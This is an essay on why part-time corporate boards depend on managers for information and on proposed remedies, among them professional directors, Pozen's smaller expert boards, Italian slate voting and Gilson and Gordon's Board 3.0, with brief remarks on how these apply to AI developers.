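# Professional directors, Board 3.0 and board staff as remedies for weak board oversight, and their use at AI developers

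## Why part-time boards depend on the managers they oversee

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its managers. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, can replace them when things go badly, and approves the accounts and the largest transactions. Managers run the business from day to day and prepare most of what the board reads about their own performance. Lawyers, investors and economists have long worried about this arrangement, and since the 1970s they have proposed ways to make boards know more and try harder.

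American boards are small, averaging 10.3 directors across the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US listed companies, and 12 at the largest companies, according to Sikora's *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (2025). Most directors are outside directors, who are not executives of the company and usually serve part-time. Many have run companies. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that 37% of the new directors who joined S&P 500 boards in 2026 were current or former chief executives and 54% had retired. Outside directors are well paid for their hours. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) reports average pay of $336,352 at S&P 500 companies, 59% of it in stock.

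The terms "outside", "independent" and "disinterested" have different meanings, as Clarke (2006) showed in *Setting the Record Straight*, although people often use them interchangeably. A partner in a law firm that depends on the company's fees is an outside director, because the company does not employ that partner, but would fail most tests of independence, which also exclude people with substantial business ties to the company. "Disinterested" usually means that a director has no personal stake in a particular transaction. All these tests concern a director's ties, so a director can pass every one and still know almost nothing about the company.

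Directors do much of their work in committees of about four members, each of which handles one subject and reports to the full board. Boards usually have at least an audit committee to oversee the accounts and the outside auditor, a compensation committee for executive pay, and a nominating or governance committee to look for new directors. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Jones, 2025) found that nearly half of Russell 3000 companies had three committees or fewer in 2025. The audit committee meets most often, with a median of nine meetings a year, compared with six for compensation and five for nominating, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles*.

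The legal minimum for board oversight is low. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors owe a duty to monitor, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They must try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore clear warnings of wrongdoing. Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that even gross negligence does not breach the duty, because a plaintiff has to show bad faith. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in mid-flight in 2024. The court found that the board had paid "substantial attention" to safety, even if its efforts had not brought much improvement.

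### From advisers to monitors

Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, estimated that independent directors held about 20% of board seats at large companies in 1950 and about 75% in 2005. He combined studies that used different samples and definitions, and he suspected the 1950 figure was too high, so the real increase was probably larger.

The board of the 1950s was an advisory body. Its members were the company's senior officers, its banker, its lawyer, perhaps a supplier, and a few nominal outsiders whom the chief executive had picked. This suited its purpose, because a chief executive who wanted advice needed people he could confide in, and he was unlikely to confide in directors whose job was to hold him to account.

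Two scandals discredited the model. The Penn Central railroad, a highly regarded company, went bankrupt in 1970. In the two years before the collapse, the board approved more than $100 million in dividends even though working capital was shrinking and debts were mounting. One director who had joined shortly before the end said of his colleagues, "They took their fees and they didn't do anything." Then the Watergate investigations uncovered illegal campaign contributions and bribes to foreign officials. Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued more than 50 public companies, and some 400 others confessed. Senior officers had often known about the payments, but outside directors had not. The law did not expect them to know, since the Delaware Supreme Court had held in 1963 that directors need not set up a system to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

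This led to the monitoring board, made up mostly of independent outside directors whose main job is to oversee managers. The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg set out the model in a 1976 book, and it soon became the conventional view. Audit committees spread with it, from 19% of manufacturing companies in 1967 to 93% in 1977. Managers at first resisted real independence, but began to favor it in the 1980s when they found that an independent board gave them some protection from hostile takeovers. After the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required listed companies to have audit committees made up only of independent directors, and the New York Stock Exchange required most of its companies to have boards with a majority of independent directors. Enron's own audit committee had consisted entirely of independent directors, and a respected accounting professor had chaired it.

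Outside directors know less about a company than the insiders they replaced. Gordon argues that this came to matter less because of stock prices. Over the decades when outsiders were replacing insiders, regulators forced companies to disclose more and share prices came to reflect more of the available information, so outside directors could judge managers by the share price without much private knowledge of the firm. This works tolerably well for financial performance but badly for a danger that only people inside the company have noticed, because share prices can't reflect information that investors don't have.

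It is doubtful that monitoring boards made companies perform better. Clarke reviewed the research and found no solid evidence that they did. The largest review he cites, by Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, found that companies tend to add independent directors after doing badly, but found no sign that this helps. Another study, by April Klein, found that companies with insiders on their finance and investment committees did better than others. This is consistent with knowledge of the business being useful, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Gordon accepts the null results but argues that comparing firms is the wrong test. If independent boards push every company to compete harder and disclose more honestly, the gains spread across the whole economy and don't show up as differences between firms. He may be right, but he acknowledges that the effect is very difficult to measure, and it would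 not show how much a given board knows about its company.

### Time, motive and information

Directors may oversee badly because they lack time, motivation or information, and a remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

Surveys suggest that independent directors spend about five or six hours a week on board work, and less per company if some respondents counted more than one board. Sikora reports that in surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), their yearly commitment rose from less than 250 hours to more than 300 over a decade. Spencer Stuart (2024) found an average of 242 hours for directors of public companies. In a separate survey of people who serve on or support public company boards, NACD (2026) found that 70% of the companies had revenue of at least $1 billion and a third had a market value of at least $10 billion. Ten directors at 300 hours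 each work a total of 3,000 hours a year, roughly as much as one and a half full-time employees.

Reading takes up a good part of that time. Before each meeting, directors receive a board pack, which contains the papers for the agenda. The average pack ran to 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a British guide. Anecdotally, the time directors set aside to read it had stayed at around four hours, or a little over a minute a page. American directors can receive between 300 and more than 500 pages across a round of board and committee meetings, according to *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (Governance Intelligence, 2026). The British and American page counts both come from research involving Board Intelligence, which sells board reporting software and has a commercial interest in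 finding that packs are too long. Still, nobody in this literature argues that directors have time to spare. Sikora doubts that their hours can rise much further before people question whether they are still independent.

Directors' motivation is harder to measure, and people have worried about it for much longer. In a 1776 passage that Gordon quotes, Adam Smith wrote that the committee-men of a trading company risked nothing worse for neglect than removal from a poorly paid post. He thought the fear of removal could never make anyone attend carefully to a business in which he had no other interest. Directors today earn far more, much of it in shares, but their pay still depends only loosely on how vigilant they are. The average yearly stock award for an S&P 500 director is worth about $200,000. Even if one director's diligence raised the share price by a tenth, that award would gain about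 $20,000, and a colleague who had skimmed the papers would gain the same amount.

Social pressure also discourages directors from challenging managers. *Rethinking the Boardroom* (Krishnamachari, Rajgopal and Iyengar, 2025) summarizes a Columbia Business School workshop where directors, investors and scholars discussed board failures. It reports that chief executives often have a large say in who joins the board and fill it from their own networks. One participant said that the first seat is the hardest to get and that "you don't get it by being a pitbull." These are the impressions of one invited group, not survey results, but they are consistent with Delaware law, under which directors who attend meetings, listen and believe that this is enough are unlikely to be held liable.

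Even a director with ample time and every reason to care would still be short of information, because managers write the board's papers. The corporate secretary, an officer of the company who organises the board's meetings, assembles the papers and strongly influences the agenda. Morrison (2026), in *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight*, says secretaries help management decide what directors need to know, and quotes one of them: "Nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there." Somebody has to choose what directors see, and half of the organisations in the same research had heard from directors that the papers were too long. But the people who make that choice work for the company's managers or alongside them. Krishnamachari and colleagues point out that outside directors typically have no staff of their own to check it.

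Suppose a committee at a food manufacturer receives a 200-page pack, written entirely by managers, a week before it meets. That is fairly generous notice, since 55% of respondents in Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (2025) got their packs less than five working days ahead. None of the four committee members has ever worked for the company or done business with it, and any of them would vote to dismiss the chief executive if the facts called for it. On page 140, a table shows that the company's plants passed 98% of their hygiene tests last quarter. The figure is correct, but it is an average over twelve plants, and nearly all the failures happened at one of them. A careful member might ask for the results plant by plant, but she has to think of the question herself, and the manager who drew up the table will answer it. If managers had left hygiene out of the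 pack, she could have studied all 200 pages without learning that there was anything to ask about. She is independent of management but knows only what management chose to tell her, which some legal scholars call information capture. The directors of an AI developer are in the same position when they read the company's own summary of its safety tests.

In 2015, products from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. Test reports had shown managers that some of the company's plants had listeria, according to the law firm Skadden (2019). Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it, according to a summary on JD Supra. The Delaware Supreme Court let their claim go forward in 2019. It became the first Caremark claim to reach trial, and the hearing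 ended in March 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

Boeing's board had a safety committee of independent directors with engineering and aviation expertise, and managers reported to it regularly. Yim and colleagues recount that a panel still blew out of a Boeing plane because workers had removed four bolts, not put them back, and made no record of the removal. Asking managers for more papers could not have revealed the missing bolts. To learn of such problems, a board needs someone who can inspect the work directly.

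Reformers have proposed four remedies. Full-time professional directors would have no other job and sit on only a few boards, so each company would get far more of their time. Board 3.0, proposed by Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, would add directors who have analysts to support them and who earn large rewards if the company does well over the long term. A board staff would be employees whom the outside directors hire, pay and dismiss, and who could examine the company for them. Board-hired advisers are outside lawyers, consultants or technical experts whom the board or a committee engages for a particular task. Opponents answer that directors with this much time and support would begin to manage the company themselves, at considerable cost, and would lose both the trust of its executives and the distance from management that makes outside directors valuable.

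## Full-time professional directors chosen by institutional investors

In *Reinventing the Outside Director* (1991), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman made the best-known case for professional directors. They blamed weak oversight on the way directors get and keep their seats. Outsiders already held most of the seats at large American companies, and the usual reform was to insist that more of them be independent. Gilson and Kraakman thought this could not be enough, because independence removes a director's reasons to favor managers but gives her no reason to work hard for shareholders.

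Suppose a retired executive with no ties to a company joins its board. The chief executive suggested her, the board nominated her, and shareholders elected her because nobody else was standing. Shareholders are unlikely to find out if she goes easy on the managers, but the managers will certainly notice if she makes trouble, and they may have a say in whether the board nominates her again. Gilson and Kraakman wanted to reverse these pressures by making directors independent of managers but dependent on shareholders. The investors who put a director on the board would follow her work and decide whether she stayed.

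Small shareholders can't choose directors carefully, because studying a director would cost them more than they could gain. Institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, have much larger stakes, and many own shares in nearly every big company. An institution that holds the whole market can't do better by selling badly run companies and buying well-run ones. Its returns improve only if companies in general improve, and better boards are one of the few ways to improve them.

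Suppose a fund owns 1% of each of 500 companies worth $20 billion apiece, for a total holding of $100 billion. If it raised one company's value by 5%, it would gain $10 million, and some of that might come at the expense of competitors it also owns. If better directors raised the value of all 500 companies by only half a percent, it would gain $500 million. The fund would need a reliable, repeatable way of choosing directors, but it would not need to understand any of the 500 businesses in detail.

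Gilson and Kraakman proposed a clearinghouse that the institutions would set up together to recruit, screen and put forward board candidates. Each full-time director would sit on about six boards, and the combined fees would provide a professional income. These directors would hold only a minority of the seats at any one company. The institutions could remove a weak director by declining to renominate her, and because they also own shares in her other companies, she would have a bad reputation there too.

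Two such directors on a board of ten could not outvote the other eight, but either could ask the food manufacturer's managers for each plant's hygiene results. Each would also have at least one colleague on the board whose career did not depend on getting along with those managers.

The corporate lawyer Ira Millstein wanted harder-working boards and argued that large companies no longer had room for "amateurs" as directors. But in *The Professional Board*, Millstein (1995) rejected a cadre of people who do nothing but sit on boards, which he called an idea from academia. He gave no reason for rejecting it. He expected boards to raise their own standards by choosing and reviewing their members more carefully. Boards would then still choose directors, an arrangement Gilson and Kraakman wanted to change.

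A more serious problem is that fund managers have little financial motive to make the clearinghouse work well. The fund in the example gains $500 million, but the money belongs to its savers. A manager who charges them 0.1% a year would collect an extra $500,000 a year, and every rival fund that owns the same companies would gain just as much without paying for the clearinghouse. Sharing the cost keeps each institution's contribution small but still leaves managers with a weak motive, and a clearinghouse that nobody supervises closely could end up recommending agreeable people.

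The plan would also add little time per company. A director who worked about 2,000 hours a year and sat on six boards would have roughly 330 hours for each, and directors in recent surveys already report spending more than 300. The plan would instead change whom directors want to please, and perhaps how much they learn from seeing six companies at once. They would still read papers written by managers. Gilson's later proposal, Board 3.0, would give directors analysts to help them review those papers.

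### Directors for companies the government had rescued

Gilson and Kraakman revived the idea during the financial crisis. By June 2009 the US government had invested more than $50 billion in General Motors, becoming its majority owner, and $83 billion in the insurer American International Group (AIG). It was helping to replace both companies' directors but had no experience choosing directors. *The Directors Guild* (Kraakman and Gilson, 2009), a *New York Times* opinion piece, proposed that the government join public pension funds and large mutual fund groups in setting up a nonprofit clearinghouse.

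Their argument again depended on who chose the directors. The Treasury could have asked search firms, or the trustees it had appointed to oversee its AIG shares, for names. But both worked for the government and would tend to pick people who put the government's interests ahead of the company's. Sitting chief executives, the usual recruits, had very little time for a company in crisis and might be too close to the executives they were supposed to judge. Professional directors from an independent clearinghouse would have the time, and they could resist a congressman who wanted to save a car plant in his district, which a chief executive could hardly do alone.

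This is slightly at odds with the 1991 article, where the problem was that directors depended too little on shareholders, while in 2009 the danger came from a shareholder with too much power. The two positions are consistent if "dependent on shareholders" means dependent on investors who hold shares in many companies and want only a good return from them. A government that is also a regulator and answers to voters has other aims too, as may a founder or family with a controlling stake.

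### Pozen's smaller, expert boards

Robert Pozen, who had run large investment firms and served on several boards, noted in *The Case for Professional Boards* (2010) that the banks rescued in the crisis had satisfied all the independence rules Congress made after Enron. He thought their boards had failed because they were too big, knew too little about banking and met too rarely.

Pozen's main example was Citigroup. In the longer version of his argument, he counted 18 directors, 16 of them independent. They included people from a chemical company, a telecoms company and a liberal arts college, but at the start of 2008 only one of the 16 had experience working in finance. He estimated that each spent about 200 hours a year on the bank. He argued that members of a group that size stop feeling responsible and wait for someone else to speak.

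Pozen proposed boards of seven, made up of the chief executive and six independent directors. One independent director would be a generalist, another would be an accounting expert who chairs the audit committee, and the rest would know the company's main line of business. The independent directors would spend at least two days a month on the company beyond regular board meetings, and could sit on no more than two public company boards. Most would be retired executives, because the people who know an industry best usually work for competitors. Pozen would therefore abolish the rules that make directors retire at 70 or 72.

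The extra days would give directors time to talk informally with staff. Pozen once served with a retired accountant who chaired the audit committee of a large Canadian company. The accountant visited its offices a couple of days a month and talked informally with finance staff at several levels. He soon understood the company's finances well enough to make sure that every important issue reached the committee. By contrast, Pozen says that the employees directors meet on the yearly board trip to a factory or regional office have usually rehearsed. He had hosted such trips as a company president. Visits like the accountant's go further toward curing information capture than anything in the 1991 plan, because the director hears from people who did not write the board pack. But they depend on managers letting staff talk freely, and the accountant told them in advance when he was coming.

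Industry expertise would also help directors notice what is missing from their board papers. Pozen gives the example of Merck, a drug maker that owned Medco, which managed prescription benefits. Medco counted patients' payments toward their drugs as its own revenue, even though it only passed the money on. Merck's distinguished audit committee was mostly unaware of this until Merck tried to sell some of Medco's shares to the public. A director from the industry would have known that some prescription benefit managers did this and could have asked about it.

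Pozen's directors would work roughly twice the hours of ordinary directors and earn about $400,000 a year, compared with an average of $213,000 at S&P 500 companies at the time. Three-quarters of their pay would come in stock or options, and they would have to keep at least half of those shares until they left the board. The total cost would barely rise because the company would pay six directors instead of ten or more. Total hours would not rise much either, since six directors working 400 hours each supply 2,400 hours a year, compared with 2,000 from ten directors working 200. Any gain would come from concentrating those hours in fewer, better-informed directors. British banks later provided some evidence on whether longer hours improve oversight.

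Pozen's professional directors differ from Gilson and Kraakman's. Gilson and Kraakman left the size of the board alone and added a few outsiders picked by investors, while Pozen would replace nearly the whole board. Board service would be his directors' main occupation but not a full-time job, since two boards at 400 hours each take up less than half a working year. Most importantly, his proposal has no equivalent of the clearinghouse. He hoped that bank regulators would insist on his model, that shareholders would campaign for it at struggling companies, or that a few confident chief executives would try it. He admitted that he had not wanted a more active board when he ran an investment firm. He also counted on a new federal rule that let large shareholders place their own candidates on the company's ballot, but a court struck it down in 2011.

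### Italy's slate voting

Italy has come closest to trying Gilson and Kraakman's way of choosing directors. Most listed Italian companies have a controlling shareholder, often a family. Under ordinary voting rules, that shareholder can elect the whole board, including the directors who count as independent. In 2005, after a series of financial scandals, Italy required listed companies to let other shareholders elect at least one director, through a system called slate voting or list voting.

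Any shareholder or group of shareholders with a large enough stake can propose a slate, a ranked list of candidates. The minimum stake is generally 2.5%, but it drops to 1% at companies worth more than €1 billion and 0.5% at those worth more than €15 billion (De Masi and Zorzi, 2020, *Enhancing Board Monitoring Tasks*). Each shareholder votes for one slate. The runner-up fills the seats reserved for the minority, usually one, and the slate with the most votes fills the rest.

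*Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016) gives the example of a nine-member board where the controlling shareholder's slate wins 53% of the votes and the institutional investors' slate wins 20%. The institutions get at least one seat. The law disqualifies a runner-up slate that has links to the winner, to stop a controlling shareholder from winning the minority seat with a decoy slate.

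Assogestioni, the association of Italian asset managers, does much of what the clearinghouse was supposed to do. It vets candidates for competence and independence and coordinates its members' slates. De Masi and Zorzi report that it put forward slates at seven companies in 2007 and 30 in 2019. Boards usually serve three-year terms, so the number of companies it covers is about three times the annual figure. The share of listed companies with at least one minority director rose from 36.5% in 2011 to 56.1% in 2021, according to figures from the Italian regulator in Diligent's *Italian activists face unique battle for board seats*.

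The institutions could often have more seats. Marchetti and colleagues found that at some companies the institutions' slate won more votes than the supposedly dominant shareholder's. The institutions still named only a couple of candidates, partly because they did not want to be seen as controlling the company. Gilson and Kraakman also proposed only a minority of seats, and the Italian experience suggests that large investors would not seek many more.

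Some Italian companies have no shareholder large enough to dominate, which makes them more like American ones. At these Italian companies, the outgoing board usually proposes the long slate and institutions a short one, as ECGI's *Italian slate voting and semi-dispersed corporate ownership* explains. Under a recent rule change, if the outgoing board's slate wins, shareholders must vote again on each of its candidates, according to Gulf Today's *Italy overhauls its corporate and financial laws* (2026). The studies of how minority directors behave all predate this change.

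Italian companies do not have to reveal how each director voted, so researchers can see only the disputes that became public. Marchetti and colleagues searched company filings and newspapers from 2003 to early 2016 and found 54 cases in which an independent director openly disagreed with the board. The director resigned in 26 cases, voted against a proposal in 23 and abstained in five. The researchers compared these with 73 cases in which an independent director resigned or abstained without any sign of a dispute.

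Minority shareholders had appointed 42.5% of the directors who broke with the board, but only 5.4% of those in the peaceful cases. Their appointees were also overrepresented among the dissenters, since directors appointed by institutional investors made up no more than about a fifth of boards. Gilson and Kraakman would predict this. However, the sample is small, and one director accounts for much of the dissent in telecommunications, the industry with the most. Directors appointed by outside investors also have more reason to tell those investors when they object, so they may look more combative than colleagues who object in private.

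Of the 23 votes against a proposal, ten concerned deals between the company and its controlling shareholder or other insiders. The law requires the company to bring these deals to the board, so a director can recognise the conflict of interest from the board papers. But slate voting gives directors no new means of discovering a danger that nobody has put on the agenda.

De Masi and Zorzi tried to measure oversight more broadly, using a commercial database's 0-to-100 scores for the boards of the largest listed Italian companies from 2008 to 2017. The average score was 57. Boards with a minority director scored about 8 points higher than others, and in a separate calculation, those with an Assogestioni director scored about 13 points higher. But the score is based on whether a company has policies for monitoring managers, carries them out and has set up the usual committees, not on what directors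 asked or found out. The calculations also leave out company size, except indirectly through board size. Earlier research found that larger companies are more likely to have minority directors, so the higher scores may simply reflect larger companies having more committees.

There is less evidence on whether these directors make companies more valuable. Companies with many minority directors tended to pay large dividends between 2005 and 2015, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *List Voting and the Role of Minority Shareholders at Controlled Companies* (2019). These dividends may benefit small shareholders, because a controlling shareholder can't divert money the company has already paid out. The pattern might also mean that institutions prefer to invest in companies that pay large dividends and nominate directors there.

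Marchetti and colleagues looked at share prices over the two days starting with the news of a dispute. When directors resigned in protest, prices rose by an average of 2.7% more than expected from market movements. When directors stayed and voted against the majority, prices fell by 0.7%, or by 1% if minority shareholders had appointed them. Each average is based on 19 or fewer cases. A fall does not show that the dissenting director did harm, because investors may have first learned of a bad deal from her vote.

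Belcredi and Enriques, in *Institutional Investor Activism* (2014), did not find enough evidence to support the fear that institutions would use their seats to strike private deals with controlling shareholders and share the gains. Italian minority directors seem to side with outside investors as a whole, as their nominators intended. An AI developer that wanted directors to put safety ahead of returns would therefore need some other body to nominate them.

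### Would a director who lives on fees speak up?

A director with no other income has more to lose from a quarrel than a wealthy retiree does. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Professional Board Directors the Answer?* favors professional directors, including mid-career managers who would make a living by sitting on five or six boards. But it acknowledges that people who depend on the pay may prefer the status quo, especially if the chief executive backed their appointment. Millstein similarly thought that the automatic fees and generous pensions companies gave ordinary directors in the 1990s could encourage complacency and loyalty to the current managers.

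Gilson and Kraakman reply that a director who fears for her seat will try to please whoever controls it. That is a problem if managers control it, but if institutions do, it gives her a reason to be vigilant, since they will judge her. Having several boards also makes her less dependent on any one of them. A director with six equally paid seats who falls out with one company risks a sixth of her income, while one of Pozen's directors would risk half of what she earns from boards. Pozen expects to recruit people rich enough not to mind the loss. The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article points out that such people may not try very hard and may leave when the company gets into trouble.

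The reply works only if institutions themselves decide who keeps a seat. If the clearinghouse only supplied a list of approved names and each company's board picked from it, directors would compete to be the least troublesome to those boards.

In Italy, the directors who broke with their boards earned an average of €113,269, compared with €45,433 for those in the peaceful cases. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that well-paid directors feel freer to disagree because they have more standing and better alternatives. This is evidence against the view that high fees discourage dissent. But larger companies probably pay more and attract more press coverage, which could produce the same pattern.

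The dissenters also held fewer board seats than the directors in the peaceful cases, with a median of four against nine. That comparison is skewed by directors in the peaceful group who resigned because they held too many positions, so it is weak evidence against a plan that gives each director six seats.

Marchetti and colleagues review studies of what happens to dissenters, which show that the fear is reasonable. Cassandra Marshall examined 287 cases in the United States between 1995 and 2006 and found that directors who resigned in open disagreement had a net loss of 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Two studies of China, where companies must disclose some dissent, reached opposite conclusions about dissenters' careers. Wei Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained seats at other companies, while Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found that they often left the market for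 directors and could lose more than a tenth of their yearly income. Ma and Khanna also found that independent directors, whom the chair of a Chinese company usually picks, were more likely to dissent once that chair had left.

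## Board 3.0: adding directors with analysts, information and strong pay

Gilson and Kraakman's plan would have changed who chooses directors, but those directors would still have depended on papers that managers wrote. Nearly thirty years later, Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, the law professor who traced the rise of independent directors, took up that problem in *Board 3.0* (2019). They described the directors of large public companies as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated." They called the old advisory board Board 1.0 and the monitoring board Board 2.0. Their third version, Board 3.0, borrows from private equity firms, which buy whole companies, oversee them closely for some years and then sell them.

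They called directors "thinly informed" because directors know mostly what managers tell them. A director who realizes this may reasonably trust the share price more than her own opinion.

Directors are under-resourced because they have nobody to prepare a critical review of a part of the business when they want one. Boards typically meet every two or three months, and regulatory matters fill much of the agenda. One of the two professors attended a board retreat where the company's general counsel handed out a year of agendas with the regulatory items blocked out, which showed that very little time was left for strategy.

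An outstanding year does not raise a director's pay, and the harm to her reputation from a scandal late in her career could outweigh the money a good decision would earn her. Gilson and Gordon accept that these incentives may make directors better at overseeing legal compliance. But they also give directors little reason to support a risky investment or defend it against critics.

### A board that does not grow with the company

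Gilson and Gordon's main complaint about the monitoring board was that "it simply does not scale." Their example was the bank JPMorgan Chase. *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2020), a revised version of the article, compared the bank in 1976, when Eisenberg published his book, with the bank in 2019. Its revenue grew from $1.8 billion to $115.6 billion and its workforce from 9,662 to 256,981. Its board shrank from 24 directors in 1975 to 11 or 12 by 2002 and stayed near that size except for a temporary increase after a merger. The bank had about 400 employees per director in the mid-1970s and more than 20,000 in 2019.

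These figures somewhat overstate the change, because the revenue figures aren't adjusted for inflation and much of the growth came from mergers with banks that had their own boards. Still, as a company grows, its chief executive can add layers of managers to check and summarize what happens below. Outside directors have no such layers, so each page they read has to cover more of the business.

JPMorgan's board was also unprepared in 2012, when the bank lost about $6.2 billion on trades known as the London Whale. The bank had at first defended the trades as a way to reduce risk.

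Gilson and Gordon saw problems with the usual remedies. A larger board works less well as a group. Extra committees let directors specialize, but what one committee learns may not reach the others. Longer hours would require much higher pay, and directors who earn more have more to lose by upsetting the managers who helped choose them.

### Judging between managers and activists

The second problem concerns activist hedge funds, which typically buy a stake in a company whose shares have done badly, publish a detailed critique and ask shareholders to elect their candidates to the board. Institutional investors now own most of the shares in most large public companies, so their votes decide these elections.

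Suppose the food manufacturer has spent $2 billion on a new production process and its share price has fallen by a third. It can't explain the process publicly without helping its competitors. An activist with 3% of the shares wants it to abandon the project and return the money to shareholders. The managers say investors are shortsighted, which Gilson and Gordon call market myopia. But the managers may be persisting with a failing project whose rewards are always a few years away, which Gilson and Gordon call hyperopia, or farsightedness.

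The directors can see the confidential plans, but mostly as managers present them. The activist's analysts may well have studied the business more closely than the directors have. So the institutions have little reason to believe the board when it assures them that the project is sound, and they end up settling a dispute about strategy without knowing the company's plans.

Directors who had studied the plans with their own analysts would be more credible, whether they defended the managers to institutional investors or told the managers that the activist was right. Gilson and Gordon compare this to deciding how long a leash managers should have when the share price falls. Board 3.0 would lengthen the leash in some cases, though not indefinitely.

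This gives managers a reason to want better-informed directors, which the 1991 plan did not. It also means Gilson and Gordon designed their model mainly to judge what a company's plans are worth, which is a different task from finding a danger that managers have missed or hidden.

### How the new directors would work

Board 3.0 is modelled on the boards of companies owned by private equity firms. These boards rarely have more than six members, including the chief executive, an outsider who knows the industry, one or two people who worked out the case for buying the company, and one or two "operators" from the private equity firm. The operators talk often with the chief executive and the managers one level down, gather information for the board, and set its agenda. The board sometimes meets weekly and can dismiss the chief executive.

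A private equity firm's senior staff and analysts spend thousands of hours a year on each company. Gilson and Gordon attribute part of private equity's high returns to this arrangement, although they acknowledge that debt and tax savings explain much of the early success.

Under Board 3.0, a public company would keep its ordinary directors, who would run the compliance committees and handle special tasks such as shareholder lawsuits. It would add "empowered" directors, who would sit on a new strategy review committee and judge the managers' strategy and how well they run the business. Gilson and Gordon do not say how many of these directors a board should have.

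A strategic analysis office inside the company would support the committee, which could also hire outside consultants. Ten full-time analysts would work about 20,000 hours a year, compared with roughly 3,000 for a board of ten part-time directors. At the food manufacturer, the analysts could rebuild the forecast for the new process from the costs at each plant and ask the engineers which assumptions they doubted. The committee could then compare its own estimate with the managers' figures.

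All this depends on access to the company's records. The law firm Debevoise, in *What Public Company Boards Can Learn from Private Equity* (2019), read the proposal as giving the new directors full access to confidential information. Gilson and Gordon say only that the committee's charter and the company's by-laws would define the committee's authority. They also don't say who would hire, promote and dismiss the analysts. If their careers depended on the chief financial officer, the analysts would have good reason not to embarrass the finance department, and the directors would again be relying on people who answer to management.

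The new directors would be in mid-career, and private equity firms would be an obvious source. Most of their pay would be company stock tied to long-term results, with the amount guided by private equity pay. Gilson and Gordon give no figure, but if a director held $5 million in stock and her work raised the share price by 10%, she would gain $500,000. An ordinary director with a typical yearly stock award would gain about $20,000 from the same rise. A good record would also help the new directors find their next positions.

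Each director could serve only a limited term at one company, to keep her from growing too close to its managers. Gilson and Gordon leave open how long the term should be and when she could sell her shares. If she could sell them all on leaving after four years, her pay would reward her for anything that raised the share price by then, even if it harmed the company later.

In their 2019 article, Gilson and Gordon also argue against hiring a firm to act as the board, which the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson had proposed. They feared that managers would choose the firm and that its partners would then try to keep the client, as had happened with auditors. At Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, the national office could only advise on accounting disagreements with a client. The regional partner made the final decision, and his pay depended on keeping the client. The consultants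 who help a strategy review committee could come under similar pressure if managers had a say in hiring them.

### Who would adopt it

Gilson and Gordon wanted Board 3.0 to be optional because paying the directors and analysts would be expensive and the new directors might clash with managers over strategy. They thought Board 3.0 would be worthwhile mainly at companies whose business is complex or hard for outsiders to understand.

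A chief executive might propose Board 3.0 if she expected investors to undervalue her plans, because inviting well-informed directors to examine them would show that she was confident in them. The existing directors might ask for it if they felt unable to oversee the business or expected an activist to challenge the company. An activist might also demand it in return for ending a campaign. Activists often settle for one or more board seats for their candidates, and under Board 3.0 those candidates would have analysts too.

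A chief executive with something to hide is unlikely to adopt Board 3.0 voluntarily. Companies with confident and competent managers might therefore adopt it first, although they need it least. An activist investor could force it on a reluctant company, but activists usually pick companies whose shares have already done badly. A company that is growing fast while concealing a serious danger might not attract one.

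The proposal also has no equivalent of the 1991 clearinghouse. Gilson and Gordon noted that institutions had remained reluctant to choose directors since then. Under their plan, the company would instead disclose the new directors' records, pay and resources, and institutions would judge the results over time. Institutions could easily count the analysts, but they would find it harder to tell whether the chief executive had steered the board toward agreeable candidates.

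Another route is for a private equity firm to become a long-term minority investor in a public company. The firm would buy a fairly large stake and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. It would also get special shares that let it elect some directors for a fixed period, after which either side could end the arrangement. In a stronger version, the firm would elect a majority of the board.

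A private equity firm already employs suitable directors and analysts, so the company would not have to build an office from scratch. The firm's investors usually commit their money for ten years, so it can be more patient than a hedge fund. The analysts would be independent of the company's managers because the firm would employ them, but they would be working for one shareholder with its own plans for making a profit. Gilson and Gordon report that some private equity managers they interviewed were sympathetic to the idea.

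### What a staffed committee might have seen at Wells Fargo

The 2020 article also discusses Wells Fargo, an American bank that came out of the 2008 financial crisis with a reputation for good management and oversight. Its managers had pushed staff to sell eight products to each customer. Under this pressure, staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge or permission, according to IMD's *Wells Fargo*, a summary of a business school case. Gilson and Gordon say that the Federal Reserve insisted on replacing all the senior managers and directors. The Fed also limited the bank's size until the bank improved its governance and risk management.

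Elizabeth Duke, who had chaired the bank's board, defended its response in a statement to the House Financial Services Committee (2020), saying it had acted immediately "once the Board was informed of the truth." By her account, the directors were willing to act but relied on others to tell them what was happening.

Gilson and Gordon spend only two sentences on the scandal and do not explain how their model would have helped. A strategy review committee would at least have had a reason to examine the sales figures, because its job would have been to test the bank's strategy. In *Why cross-selling is part of Wells Fargo's strategy*, Perez (2014) called cross-selling the most important part of the bank's operating strategy.

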